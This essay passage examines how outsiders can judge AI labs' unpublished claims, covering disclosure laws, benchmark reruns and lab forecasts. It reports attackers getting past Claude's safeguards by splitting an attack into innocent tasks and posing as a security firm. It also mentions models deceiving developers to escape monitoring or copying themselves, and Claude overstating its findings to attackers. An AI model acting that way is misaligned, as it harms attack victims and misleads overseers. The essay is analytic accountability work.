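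Sharing evidence privately with outside readers also creates a security risk. In August, METR (2026) disclosed that in March attackers had stolen one of its keys for using public models. In May, attackers probed its public systems and tried unsuccessfully to reach internal data through an endpoint that METR had left exposed by mistake. METR believes that they got no sensitive information, but it treated both incidents as near misses. A lab can fairly object that each additional reader gives attackers another target, but that objection better supports choosing a few well-protected readers than having none.

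A lab can be ordered to disclose user conversations in a lawsuit even when it raises privacy concerns. In the copyright case that The New York Times and other publishers brought against OpenAI, the company cited its users' privacy in resisting a demand for 20 million ChatGPT conversations. A judge accepted the concern but found it sufficient to remove identifying details and restrict access to the other side's lawyers and experts under a protective order. Aggregate figures seldom raise the same concern. In October 2025 OpenAI published an estimate that 0.15% of its weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, without exposing any of those users.

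The law does sometimes forbid disclosure. Knowledge about nuclear weapons is often classified, so Anthropic worked with the US National Nuclear Security Administration to build a filter that separates dangerous nuclear conversations from harmless ones. Anthropic could not publish the classified knowledge behind the filter, but it did report that the filter was 96% accurate in early tests.

Securities law also limits what a company can say before it first sells shares to the public. The company must avoid publicity that could stir up demand outside its prospectus, the document that describes the offer. In 2004, Playboy published an interview with Google's founders shortly before the company's shares went on sale, and Google responded by adding the interview to its prospectus. The rules still allow the kind of factual information that a company regularly gives its customers. They can explain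 why a company releases a result late or in a legal filing, but seldom why it never releases the result at all.

### Reasons labs leave out

Labs have announced some limits on publishing. OpenAI said in its 2018 charter that it expected safety and security concerns to reduce its traditional publishing. Anthropic wrote in 2023 that it generally did not publish work on making models more capable, because it did not want to speed up progress. Such policies seem reasonable, but they also give managers an acceptable reason to cite when they block a paper they dislike for other reasons.

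In April 2025 the Financial Times reported, citing current and former researchers, that Google DeepMind had made papers harder to publish and imposed a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI. The researchers also said the company was reluctant to release work that made Google's Gemini model look bad compared with its competitors. One said it had blocked a paper on weaknesses in ChatGPT because publishing it might seem hostile. The company replied that it remained committed to research and that its teams could still publish under the new policies. A person close to the company denied that it blocked papers on security flaws and pointed to its policy of giving companies time to fix such flaws before publication.

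WIRED published a similar account of OpenAI that December. Four people told the magazine that the company had become more guarded about research showing that AI harms the economy. One economist, Tom Cunningham, had left after writing to colleagues that the team was torn between doing rigorous analysis and advocating for the company. OpenAI said its economic research had grown under a chief economist. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, had told staff that the company should build solutions as well as publish on hard subjects.

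The accounts come mostly from unnamed staff, and neither proves that a particular result was suppressed. A researcher whose work was rejected may blame politics for a decision that was about quality. The six-month embargo is the firmest detail, and it could have an ordinary commercial motive. Still, some embarrassing results probably go unpublished, because the people who decide on publication usually work for the company that would be embarrassed.

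The test with summaries and ranges doesn't detect this motive directly, because a summary of an embarrassing conclusion is embarrassing too. The lab will refuse every substitute, usually citing one of the respectable reasons. Comparing what a lab publishes over time works better. The need to protect training secrets doesn't depend on whether results are good, so if a lab publishes a safety score while it is improving and later says it is too sensitive to publish, protecting those secrets was probably never the reason. Leike's essay was published once the alignment results had turned encouraging, but a single case proves little. An outsider who keeps a list of the measures a lab reports will notice when one disappears.

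Investors give labs reasons to exaggerate as well as to hide. A company's value may rise on news that its model has made research much faster and fall on news that the same model resists control. A lab that wants to please investors will therefore be most tempted to withhold safety results, or details that make a capability result look less impressive.

### Does secrecy make AI safer?

METR's case against secret development begins with the timing of safety tests. Companies usually evaluate a model before releasing it to the public, which makes sense for risks that come from customers, but a powerful model can also harm the public while it is still inside the company. Thieves may steal it, employees may misuse it, and a model with goals its makers did not intend might sabotage research or copy itself elsewhere. If the lab announces the model only at release, people have been exposed to these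 risks without knowing about them or agreeing to them.

METR adds that people can prepare for what they know about. For example, an image generator without safeguards can produce convincing photographs of events that never happened. People who know that such a model exists can distrust suspicious pictures, which makes it harder for anyone with access to the model to fool them.

*Beware delaying public deployment*, a mid-2026 essay from AI Futures Notes, takes the worry about internal use further. If a lab uses a model with bad goals to design its successor, the model can pass those goals on, and a safety test just before the successor's public release will come too late. Meanwhile, outsiders who have only older models will underestimate what is happening. The essay tentatively advises labs and governments not to delay public releases unless they also slow development and internal use. It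 says that releasing Mythos soon after Anthropic trained it would have been preferable.

The author concedes that delay probably reduces misuse in the short term, and that defenders would gain time if they alone had the newest models. Public release also helps other companies automate their research or train on a model's outputs, which the author calls "plausibly the biggest downside". The author thinks the benefits outweigh this, but says they could easily change their mind.

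People who favour more secrecy argue mainly that disclosure would help competitors. If a lab published its best internal measurements, gave outsiders access to unreleased models and let employees describe how they use them, rivals would learn which research directions work and could use the evidence to raise money. One reply is that rivals are already competing about as hard as they can. Another is that determined rivals will find out anyway. The Manhattan Project kept its work secret from most of Congress but not from the Soviet Union. That comparison is weaker for rival American companies, which are presumably worse at spying on one another than the Soviet Union was at spying on the project.

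Whether withholding evidence is justified depends largely on what the leading lab would do with its lead. If it would spend the extra months on safety, keeping rivals behind could be worth leaving the public less informed. If it would use them to go faster, the public loses its chance to object and gets nothing in return. Openness also helps careless labs learn from careful ones, though the reverse is possible. Published evidence can't settle any of this, since it depends on how leading labs would behave in a situation that hasn't arisen.

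People who argue for secrecy and people who argue for disclosure are often talking about different information. A competitor would benefit from a new training method or from access to the model. It would gain almost nothing from a count of safety incidents or from the rule a lab uses to decide whether to continue. The hardest case is a measurement such as the ratio of research speed. A rival would learn nothing technical from it, but the rival's investors may spend more after seeing it. So the argument for secrecy is strong for methods, weaker for measurements and very weak for a lab's decision rules.

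METR proposes a similar division between what labs should disclose and what they may withhold. In its January 2025 post, METR accepts that labs need not share everything and compares AI capabilities to newly found software flaws, which responsible researchers don't announce immediately. It asks labs to test for dangerous capabilities before widespread internal use and to publish policies on how they will disclose those capabilities, reduce the risks of internal use and decide whether to build larger models. Stronger whistleblower protections would give the public some assurance that labs follow these policies.

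Two months later METR sent the US government recommendations that went beyond voluntary sharing. It wanted mandatory reports of training runs and deployments above a certain scale, and outside oversight of the largest developers' safety plans. It also asked the government to measure how far the leading developers had automated their own research. *Preparing for Automated AI R&D*, from the Washington think tank Institute for Progress, similarly proposes that companies publish information on trends in automation and that Congress require transparency about its risks.

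### What labs must disclose

State legislators have since adopted part of this programme. California enacted *Senate Bill No. 53*, known as SB 53, in September 2025. New York's RAISE Act, rewritten by *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), copies much of it. Both apply to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and their heaviest duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. Illinois has also passed a law, which takes effect in 2027. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the conservative-leaning think tank AEI, calls mandatory transparency the right starting point because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can.

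The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary way for companies to show that they meet their duties under the AI Act. The European Commission published it in July 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, but Meta refused. Companies that don't sign must still meet the Act's requirements another way.

| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status in late 2026 | In force since January | Takes effect January 1, 2027 | Voluntary, though the AI Act behind it is binding |
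| Public documents | Safety framework, and a report with each new model deployed | The same | Summaries of the framework and model reports, where needed to assess or reduce serious risks |
| Confidential documents | Summaries of internal-use risk assessments, to the Office of Emergency Services | The same, to an office in the Department of Financial Services | Fuller framework and model reports, to the Commission's AI Office |
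| Serious incidents | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours | Within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Largest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Under the Act, 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

New York is preparing to enforce its law. Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) reported in November that registration had opened for large developers, who must register by January 1. A week later, the state's attorney general announced a dedicated enforcement unit, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). In Europe, the AI Act's timetable gave the Commission power to fine providers of general-purpose models from August 2026.

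Under the two state laws, a developer must publish a report on a model's catastrophic risks when it deploys the model. Deploying means making the model available to a third party, unless the main purpose is development or evaluation. Anthropic therefore has no duty under these laws to publish such a report on Model 2 while only its own staff use it, but a limited release to selected business partners would create one.

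Regulators learn more than the public about internal models. Under SB 53, a large developer sends California a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. In New York, the developer can use a different schedule only if the state office agrees. Both states exempt these summaries from public-records requests, so officials could hold a summary that contradicts a lab's reassuring public statement, and a journalist would have no right to see it. Developers also write the summaries themselves, and California's law doesn't give the receiving office a general power to inspect the model or demand the underlying data.

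Incident reports have a similar limit. Both state laws treat a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring as a critical safety incident if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases catastrophic risk. The theft of a model's weights counts as such an incident only if it results in death or injury. The EU code is stricter on theft, since it asks signatories to report serious security breaches, including stolen weights, within five days.

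California will publish anonymised totals of reported incidents each year from 2027, and New York from 2028. The totals could show outsiders whether incidents are becoming more common, but not which labs had them.

### What labs may redact

Both states let a developer redact the documents it must publish in order to protect trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. The developer must describe the character of each redaction and the reason for it, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted text for five years. The final version of New York State's rule is in *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1421*. The EU code lets signatories remove material from their published summaries if publishing it would weaken safety measures or reveal sensitive commercial information.

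The American lists of permitted reasons for redaction do not include accelerating competitors or avoiding embarrassment. A lab that wants to redact material because it would help competitors has to argue that the material is a trade secret or that publishing it would endanger the public. The rule should help readers a little, since a lab that has to write down a reason can be held to it later. But it covers only documents that the law requires, so it did not apply to what Anthropic cut from METR's November assessment. METR's agreement with the company served the same purpose in that case.

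A lab can also avoid redacting evidence by leaving it out of the document in the first place. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) noted that Anthropic had not asked for comment on any specific redactions in its February report. But the report relied substantially on internal tests, internal monitoring and a staff survey that readers saw only in summary. Neither state law requires a lab to list what it left out in this way, so visible redactions are a poor guide to how much is missing.

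METR's proposal to measure research automation has had the least success. If a developer chooses to list automated research as a danger in its safety framework, its risk assessments must cover it. But neither state law requires a lab to publish how much AI speeds up its work. Anthropic voluntarily published its survey of 130 staff and its figures on merged code, and it could stop publishing such figures at any time.

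### False statements and whistleblowers

SB 53 and the RAISE Act also forbid developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or about how they manage that risk. The ban should cover blog posts and interviews, since it isn't limited to official documents. It exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances.

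The ban on misleading statements gives outsiders some reason to trust a plain factual claim, such as a statement that a lab ran a certain test. It gives them less reason to trust a judgment such as "very low" risk, because a lab could be wrong about that and still have been reasonable. METR's criticism of the February report would not show a violation, because METR agreed with the conclusion. Claims about productivity are mostly outside the ban unless they also amount to claims about catastrophic risk. The laws don't define "misleading", so it is unclear how a court would treat a public statement that is firmer than the lab's private one. Only the state attorneys general can sue. California's maximum penalty is $1 million, which is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company that takes in $500 million and a much smaller share for the largest labs.

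Employees are often the only people who could show that a company's statement was false. In 2024 OpenAI faced a scandal over exit agreements that threatened to take departing employees' vested shares if they criticised the company. It dropped the terms and said it had never taken back anyone's shares. SB 53 now forbids frontier developers to stop certain employees from reporting a specific and substantial danger to the public or a violation of the law, or to punish them for doing so. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates to the person who reported. If an employee sues and shows that the report contributed to a punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way without the report.

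SB 53's whistleblower protection covers only employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing" the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer who sees an alarming result may not qualify. California's general whistleblower law still protects other staff who report a violation. Employees covered by SB 53 may go to the state attorney general, a federal authority or the right people inside the company. The law does not protect conversations with reporters, so Mills's sources at Anthropic and OpenAI could not have relied on it when they spoke to Axios. The RAISE Act has no whistleblower section, so staff in New York must rely on the state's general labour law. The EU's general whistleblower rules have covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026.

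Investors have stronger legal remedies than the public. When a US company registers shares for sale, buyers can sue if the registration statement contains a material falsehood or omits a fact needed to keep it from misleading them. They don't have to prove that the company meant to deceive. For other statements, including those by private companies raising money, investors must prove intent or recklessness under the main federal anti-fraud rule.

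Two Supreme Court decisions show how this applies to unpublished findings. In *Omnicare* (2015) the Court held that a sincere opinion in a registration statement isn't false merely because it proves wrong. The opinion can still mislead if the company omits facts about how it reached it, and those facts conflict with what a reasonable investor would assume from the statement. A lab that wrote "we believe our models are safe" without disclosing that its own testers had objected could be liable on that ground. In *Macquarie* (2024) the Court held that pure silence does not violate the anti-fraud rule's ban on misleading statements, although half-truths do.

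A claim in a share prospectus therefore deserves somewhat more trust than the same claim in a blog post, because lawyers will have asked what supports it. The difference is smaller for predictions than for statements about the past. But securities law protects investors, so a company only has to worry about omitting facts that matter to them. A finding that frightens safety researchers but doesn't change expected profits may not meet that standard.

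## How earlier lab claims fared once they could be checked

Outsiders who can't see the evidence for a new claim can still look at how older claims held up. Some became checkable when the lab released the model or gave outside testers access, or when the date of a forecast passed. In most of these cases the lab's number was accurate. The claim meant less than it had seemed to when the number described something narrower than readers had assumed, such as a version that was never sold or the best of many attempts.

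### Scores that anyone can rerun

GPQA Diamond is a set of very hard multiple-choice science questions, and anyone who buys access to a model can test it on them. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, compared its own results with the published ones for the best model it had tested from each of eight developers.

| Model | Published score (%) | Epoch's score (%) | Epoch's standard error |
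|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.7 | 84.5 | 2.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9 | 73.2 | 3.2 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5 | 71.7 | 3.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8 | 67.0 | 2.8 |
| Grok 4 | 87.5 | 87.0 | 2.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4 | 84.8 | 2.6 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1 | 70.7 | 2.7 |
| Mistral Large | 48.6 | 51.3 | 2.7 |

None of the eight differs by more than measurement error. Epoch divided each gap by its standard error and would have called the difference significant at a ratio of about two. The highest ratio was one. (Mistral had not published a score, so Epoch used a third party's figure that the company had endorsed. That leaves seven true self-reports.)

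With standard errors of 2 to 3.2 points, a lab could have inflated its score by roughly four to six points before Epoch's test flagged it. Six of the seven self-reported scores are higher than Epoch's, and the average difference across all seven is 1.1 points. If the errors are independent, the uncertainty on that average is about one point, so the excess could be slight inflation or chance. Either way, a one-point difference on GPQA Diamond is too small to change anyone's decision.

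One earlier gap was much larger. Anthropic reported a GPQA Diamond score of 65% for the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while Epoch AI got an average of 55%, give or take 3, over 16 runs. This model isn't in the table because Epoch included only one per developer. Epoch attributed the gap to test settings but could not identify which ones, because evaluators often don't report their prompt or their temperature (how much randomness they allow in the model's answers). Epoch has since found that developers' scores match independent runs even though evaluators all run this simple test differently, so the ten-point gap looks like an exception. But GPQA Diamond is only one test, and a lab might be less careful with a benchmark that fewer people rerun.

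### The best of many attempts

An accurate score can still mislead if the lab picked it from many. On the website Chatbot Arena, users compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one, and the site ranks models by these votes. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) analysed two million of these comparisons and found that the site let a few companies test several private versions of a model at once and publish only the score they preferred. It counted 10 private versions from Google and 27 from Meta between January and March 2025, when Meta was about to release its Llama 4 models. Meta had 16 more on the site's separate leaderboard for models that handle images.

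Each version's score depends partly on its quality and partly on luck, because a limited number of people vote on it. The version with the highest score therefore tends to have been lucky. Suppose a company submits 27 identical copies of a model and each score has a 95% margin of error of 21 points, which implies a standard deviation of about 11. On average, the highest-scoring copy will score about 21 points above the model's true level.

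Singh and colleagues tried this on the real site. They submitted two identical copies of a small model, Aya-Vision-8B, without telling the organisers they were the same. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. They then submitted two different versions of a larger model, each slightly better than the other on some internal tests. These scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between. In both pairs the margins of error overlap, so the differences could be due to chance, but a company that publishes only the higher score still benefits from them.

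The experiment was small, with only two pairs, and most of the researchers work for Cohere, which makes the Aya models and competes with the companies they criticise. Singh and colleagues could not see the scores of Meta's private versions, so they could not measure what Meta gained. Private testing also has an ordinary use, since a developer often finishes with several candidates and has to choose one. It becomes misleading when the developer publishes the winner's score without disclosing that it tested others. Singh and colleagues asked the site to publish every score, including those of private versions, and to cap the number of private versions a company can test at once, for example at three.

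In April 2025, Meta advertised a high Arena score for Llama 4 Maverick, but it had chosen to show a flattering result from a variant tuned for conversation, not the model that people could download. But Meta's GPQA Diamond score for Maverick, which anyone could rerun, held up in Epoch's comparison.

### The o3 that OpenAI tested and the o3 it sold

When OpenAI announced its reasoning model o3 in December 2024, it reported that o3 had solved more than 25% of FrontierMath, a collection of extremely difficult mathematics problems created by Epoch AI. The previous best score was about 2%. OpenAI's research chief said at the time that the result came from internal runs that used computing power aggressively. Epoch tested the model when it came out in April 2025 and got about 10%. Crouse (2025), in *OpenAI's o3*, took the discrepancy as a reason to scrutinise AI benchmarks closely.

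Epoch, quoted by BusinessGhana, explained that OpenAI might have used better software around the model, more computing power per problem or a different set of problems. The two versions of FrontierMath had 180 and 290 problems. The ARC Prize Foundation, which had tested the December model on its own benchmark, said that the public o3 was a different model, tuned for chat and products, and that every version on sale was smaller than the one the foundation had tested.

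OpenAI's claim in December that it had a system that could solve a quarter of FrontierMath's problems was probably true, although no outsider reran that system on the benchmark. Anyone who expected the same result from the o3 they could buy would have overestimated its score by a factor of two and a half. By the end of 2025, the best score had passed that level and reached 40.7%, according to Epoch AI.

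Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that OpenAI commissioned 300 of the benchmark's questions, owns them, and can see the questions and solutions for all but 50. That doesn't show that OpenAI trained on them. But when a lab has answers to a test, it should report its score on the withheld questions separately if it wants outsiders to trust the result.

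### What outsiders found in Mythos Preview

Before Anthropic made claims about Mythos Preview's hacking ability, it had made a claim about an earlier model's security skills that fared poorly when checked. In 2024 its head of information security, Jason Clinton, wrote that the company's Opus model could find complex security flaws in source code with trivial prompting. According to The Stack, a technology news site, the researcher Sean Heelan examined the published example and found that the model appeared to have invented both the flaw and the fix. Clinton replied that the post was for a broad, non-expert audience.

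The April 2026 claim was much larger. As summarised in *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, it was that Mythos Preview had on its own found and exploited previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. This time Anthropic withheld the model from the public and gave it only to selected organisations, through a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could secure their software. Marcus's *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?* quoted a sceptic who accepted some of the results but suspected they were "overhyped". The sceptic asked under what conditions the model had found the flaws and how much humans had helped. Outsiders with access answered some of these questions within weeks.

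The AI Security Institute, a British government body, tested the model first and reported the results in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. Mythos Preview succeeded on 73% of expert-level exercises in which a model has to break into a system and retrieve a hidden file or code. No model had completed any exercise at that level before April 2025. The institute also ran a 32-step simulated attack on a company network, which it estimated would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model.

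These were easier targets than a well-run company would be. The simulated network had no defenders responding to the attack, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. The AI Security Institute therefore concluded only that the model could attack small, weakly defended systems once someone had given it network access. The model also failed to complete a second simulation, of an industrial control system, though the institute later reported that the model's final version completed it in 3 of 10 attempts.

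Two months later, Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) gathered the public evidence and separated two skills that Anthropic had announced together. One is exploiting a known flaw, which means working out how to use it to crash a program or take control of it. The other is finding flaws.

Anthropic's claim about exploitation held up. Epoch combined about fifteen benchmarks into a single index and found that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% interval: 3 to 13 months), while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (1 to 5 months). Some people had seen little difference between the two models, partly because early comparisons used an unfinished version of Mythos Preview and partly because both models scored close to the maximum on several tests. The index includes some of Anthropic's own results, but three of the four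 tests that contributed most to the jump came from outside the company, so the finding doesn't depend on trusting Anthropic.

The evidence on finding flaws was harder to interpret. Across 21 notable organisations, the number of serious flaws on public record was 142% above its 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. But Project Glasswing offered up to $100 million in free use of the model, and a search with that much funding might have found many of the same flaws with an older model, so Epoch AI could not separate the effect of the model from that of the spending.

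The test on curl, a widely used code library, is informative because its maintainers had reportedly already searched it with several AI tools. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms, and the lead maintainer saw no evidence that it did better than the earlier tools. The startup AISLE reported that small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased, though recognising a flaw is easier than finding it in a large body of code. Some of Anthropic's partners were more impressed. Mozilla rated the model as highly as elite security researchers, although it found no new kinds of flaw. Epoch did not treat the partners as neutral because they had received free use of the model.

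Epoch concluded that Mythos Preview and earlier models were all very good at finding flaws. Mythos Preview's clearer advantages were fewer false alarms and better judgment of which flaws were serious. Settling how large the gain was would require giving an old model and a new one the same code and budget. Anthropic could have published that comparison in April without revealing any unpatched flaws.

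In June, Anthropic released Mythos 5, which did modestly better on hacking tests, and Fable 5, a model of the same class for general use. Many more people could then try a model of this kind, but Fable 5's safeguards passed some requests to a weaker model. A customer who tested Fable 5's hacking ability might instead be testing the safeguards or the weaker model, so the public release was not a full check on the April claim.

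It also did not settle whether Mythos Preview had been too dangerous to release. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers December 2025 to August 2026, reports that only one of its misuse cases involved Fable or Mythos-class models, and in that case someone was illicitly copying a model's abilities. The safeguards and the delay may have worked, or the danger may have been smaller than Anthropic feared. Attackers may also have avoided detection, and Anthropic chose which cases to publish.

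### An attack that only Anthropic could see

In November 2025, Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* drew on the company's private logs to describe an operation it had detected that September. The attackers had used Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, against about thirty technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and had broken into a small number of them. To get around Claude's safeguards, they split the attack into innocent-looking tasks and told the model that it was working for a security firm. Anthropic reported that AI had done 80–90% of the work, and said with "high confidence" that the attackers were a group sponsored by the Chinese state.

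Anthropic's logs support some of these claims better than others. Anthropic can see what people ask Claude to do and what Claude does in response, so it was well placed to know that someone had used the model in an attack. Claude's share of the work is less certain. Anthropic's full report bases that figure on the pace, volume and pattern of activity, and acknowledges that the company can see only the use of Claude. Work the attackers did elsewhere, such as building the software that directed the model, would not necessarily appear in the logs. The full report gives no reasons for attributing the attack to China.

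Anthropic also had to correct the summary the next day, changing the AI's activity from thousands of requests per second to thousands of requests, often several per second. That is still faster than a person could work, so the argument holds, but the mistake was in a detail Anthropic used to show how little humans had been involved.

Security researchers complained mostly about what Anthropic's report left out. Such reports normally include indicators of compromise, traces such as web addresses and file fingerprints that other organisations can look for on their own networks. Anthropic published none, and it did not name the attackers' hacking tools. One specialist, who writes as djnn, said that little of the information was verifiable. The Stack also quoted Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, who accused Anthropic of scaring people so that governments would regulate open models out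 of existence. Meta released such models, so his accusation deserves some discounting, but the complaint about missing indicators doesn't depend on anyone's motives.

The report included some facts that an advertisement would have left out. Claude often exaggerated its findings to the attackers and sometimes claimed to have passwords that did not work. Including these details is some evidence that Anthropic was describing a real investigation, but not that it had identified the right country.

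No outside investigator appears to have publicly confirmed the campaign or the attribution since. In February 2026, Google wrote that attackers were "beginning to show interest" in building AI agents to help develop malware and tools, which sounds much less advanced than what Anthropic had described three months earlier. By May, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described attackers' use of AI as industrial in scale. That makes the November account more plausible, but it isn't evidence of who carried out the September 2025 operation.

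Anthropic's later reporting was better. Martin (2026), in *Anthropic caught Russia-linked spies using Claude in hacking operations*, reported that the company's September 2026 threat report included indicators of compromise and that security experts had largely applauded it. For the Russia-linked campaign, Anthropic could also cite an investigation by Microsoft. The report still gave no figure for the total misuse Anthropic detects, but it showed that the company could publish checkable material without opening its logs. For the November case, an outsider can reasonably accept that attackers used Claude extensively, while leaving open who they were and how much of the work Claude did.

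### Forecasts by people inside the labs

Outsiders can grade forecasts without seeing any private evidence behind them. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared predictions with the last 18 months of progress. The general public and superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events, were among the furthest off, and both expected too little progress. AI experts did better but still underestimated it. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and Todd's rule of thumb is that what they said would happen in six months took six to 18.

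Some forecasts were much too cautious. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but the two companies passed $100 billion in July. In a December 2024 survey, the median AI researcher expected AI to take until about 2054 to solve a famous open mathematics problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. OpenAI published an AI-made solution to one of them in September 2026. Todd predicted a score of 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, but models reached 94% by September.

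"Almost everyone" is too strong for forecasts over shorter periods. Epoch AI reviewed a survey about progress in 2025 and found that the median forecast for FrontierMath, 40%, was almost exactly right. On Cybench, a hacking benchmark, the median forecast was 62% and the result was 82%.

How accurate company leaders' predictions have been also depends on how strictly one treats dates. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), an anonymous website, had settled only five predictions by September and marked four as missed. Three of those came from company leaders: Anthropic's Dario Amodei on AI writing 90% of code by 2025, OpenAI's Sam Altman on agents joining the workforce that year, and Elon Musk on AI becoming smarter than any human by the end of it. Five widely publicized predictions are a poor sample, but Amodei's shows how the site and Todd can both be right.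 His forecast missed its date, but AI's share of Anthropic's own code was more than 80% in May 2026, which is close to 90% and within Todd's longer range. However, Anthropic is only one company, and an unusually enthusiastic user of AI.

People outside the labs made similar errors in the same direction as leaders did, so what leaders could see inside their companies may not explain why they did well. *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and others published in 2025, predicted very fast progress. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) checked its numerical forecasts in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* and estimated that progress had been running at about 65% of the predicted pace. They raised the estimate to about 75% in July. At that pace, something forecast to take six months takes eight. Progress was also unusually fast throughout this period, so anyone who habitually predicts rapid change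 would have scored well, with or without private information. Leaders' forecasts deserve some weight as predictions of direction, but their dates have usually been too early.

### Did the labs expect a check?

Labs could see many of these checks coming, which affects how much the record can reveal about claims that nobody can check.

| Claim | What happened to it | Could the lab expect a check? |
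|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond scores | Held up, apart from one ten-point gap | Yes, from any customer |
| Chatbot Arena scores | Flattering, because companies could pick the best of several | Not of the private versions |
| o3 on FrontierMath | Shrank from over 25% to about 10% | Yes for the released model, not for the one in the announcement |
| Mythos Preview exploiting flaws | Held up | Yes, from government testers and partners |
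| Mythos Preview finding flaws | Real skill, uncertain improvement | Partly, since no one had a comparison at equal cost |
| The 2025 espionage campaign | Unconfirmed | Hardly at all |
| Leaders' forecasts | Right direction, dates too early | Yes, with time |

A lab about to sell a model has a strong reason not to publish a score that its customers will refute within a week. It has much less reason to be careful about a model it never intends to release, or about what its staff said in an internal survey, so the good record on GPQA Diamond doesn't necessarily extend to those claims. The table is consistent with labs being more accurate when they expect a check, but it doesn't prove this, because it has only seven rows and a test score is easier to get right than the identity of a hacker.

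A better test comes from cases where a lab based a public statement on private evidence that an outsider later read, as in METR's two reviews of Anthropic's risk reports. Both times METR agreed that the risk was low, but Anthropic's public wording was more reassuring than the evidence behind it, in February about the staff survey and in August about the speed of research. These are only two cases from one company, though, and Anthropic gave METR the private material itself, so they show little about how a lab words a claim when it expects that no outsider will ever see the evidence.

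## How far to change one's mind on an unpublished finding

Most people believe smoking causes lung cancer, though few have read the studies. *Epistemic Dependence* (Hardwig, 1985) uses examples like this to argue that people can't avoid relying on evidence they don't have. Someone who tried to check everything personally would end up with cruder and less reliable beliefs than someone who trusted the right experts. It can be enough to have good reasons to believe that the expert has good reasons. An outsider who can't see a lab's data has at best this kind of second-hand reason, and has to decide how strong it is.

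### Trusting experts without their evidence

Hardwig's main example is a physics article on charmed particles with 99 authors. About 50 physicists spent perhaps 50 person-years collecting the data, and many of the authors would not have known how the team arrived at a given number. But other physicists could read the article and design a better experiment, and one participant expected some group to do so within three years. So a reader relied both on the team and on rivals who would expose a mistake.

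Outside experts can't offer competing assessments of an unpublished finding, because they don't have access to the work behind it. A professor of machine learning may know exactly how to judge a test for deception in AI models, but can't judge a test that the lab hasn't shown to anyone outside.

Hardwig thinks a layperson should usually defer to an expert, but allows some grounds for refusing. The expert may have an interest in the outcome, may be lying or hiding an error, or may be giving in to pressure from colleagues. These suspicions matter less among experts, who can test an argument on its merits and will expose a biased colleague. When the evidence is private, nobody outside the lab can test the argument this way, so outside experts have as much reason as laypeople to ask about motives.

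*Experts* (Goldman 2001) lists five sources of evidence that a layperson could use to choose between two experts who disagree, and secrecy weakens most of them.

| Goldman's test | What remains of it when the evidence is private |
|---|---|
| Arguments the experts give | Little, and it can mislead |
| Agreement from other experts | Little, since the people who have seen the evidence usually work together |
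| Other experts' appraisals, including credentials | Evidence of general competence, but not about this result |
| Interests and biases | Nearly all of it |
| Track record | Useful for the kinds of claim that later became checkable |

The first test can mislead when a finding is unpublished. Goldman expects laypeople who can't follow the arguments to judge the experts by how they debate. If one expert rebuts every point and the other rebuts none, the first is probably better informed. But a lab researcher can meet any objection by replying that internal results show otherwise, and the critic has no answer. The researcher will then seem to win even if the results are poor.

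Goldman thought track records might be the best evidence of expertise. Few people can work out today whether Santa Fe will have a solar eclipse on April 22, 2130, but anyone there that day will be able to see whether it happens. An astronomer who keeps getting such predictions right must have some special knowledge, even if nobody else understands the method. Labs' past claims provide the same kind of evidence for benchmark scores and dated forecasts, but not for claims about a model that the lab never releases, because outsiders never get a chance to check them.

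A 2024 reply to Goldman, *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, expresses doubt that this kind of evidence will reliably lead a layperson to a better justified judgment. The doubt is most serious when the layperson has to choose between experts who disagree. An outsider judging a lab's claim can often settle for a partial change in confidence, such as from 20% to 40%.

### How likely was the lab to say this anyway?

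Goldman applies Bayes' rule, the standard rule for changing a probability in response to evidence. It is easiest to use with odds, so that a 20% chance becomes odds of 1 to 4:

odds after the statement = odds before × P(statement if true) / P(statement if false)

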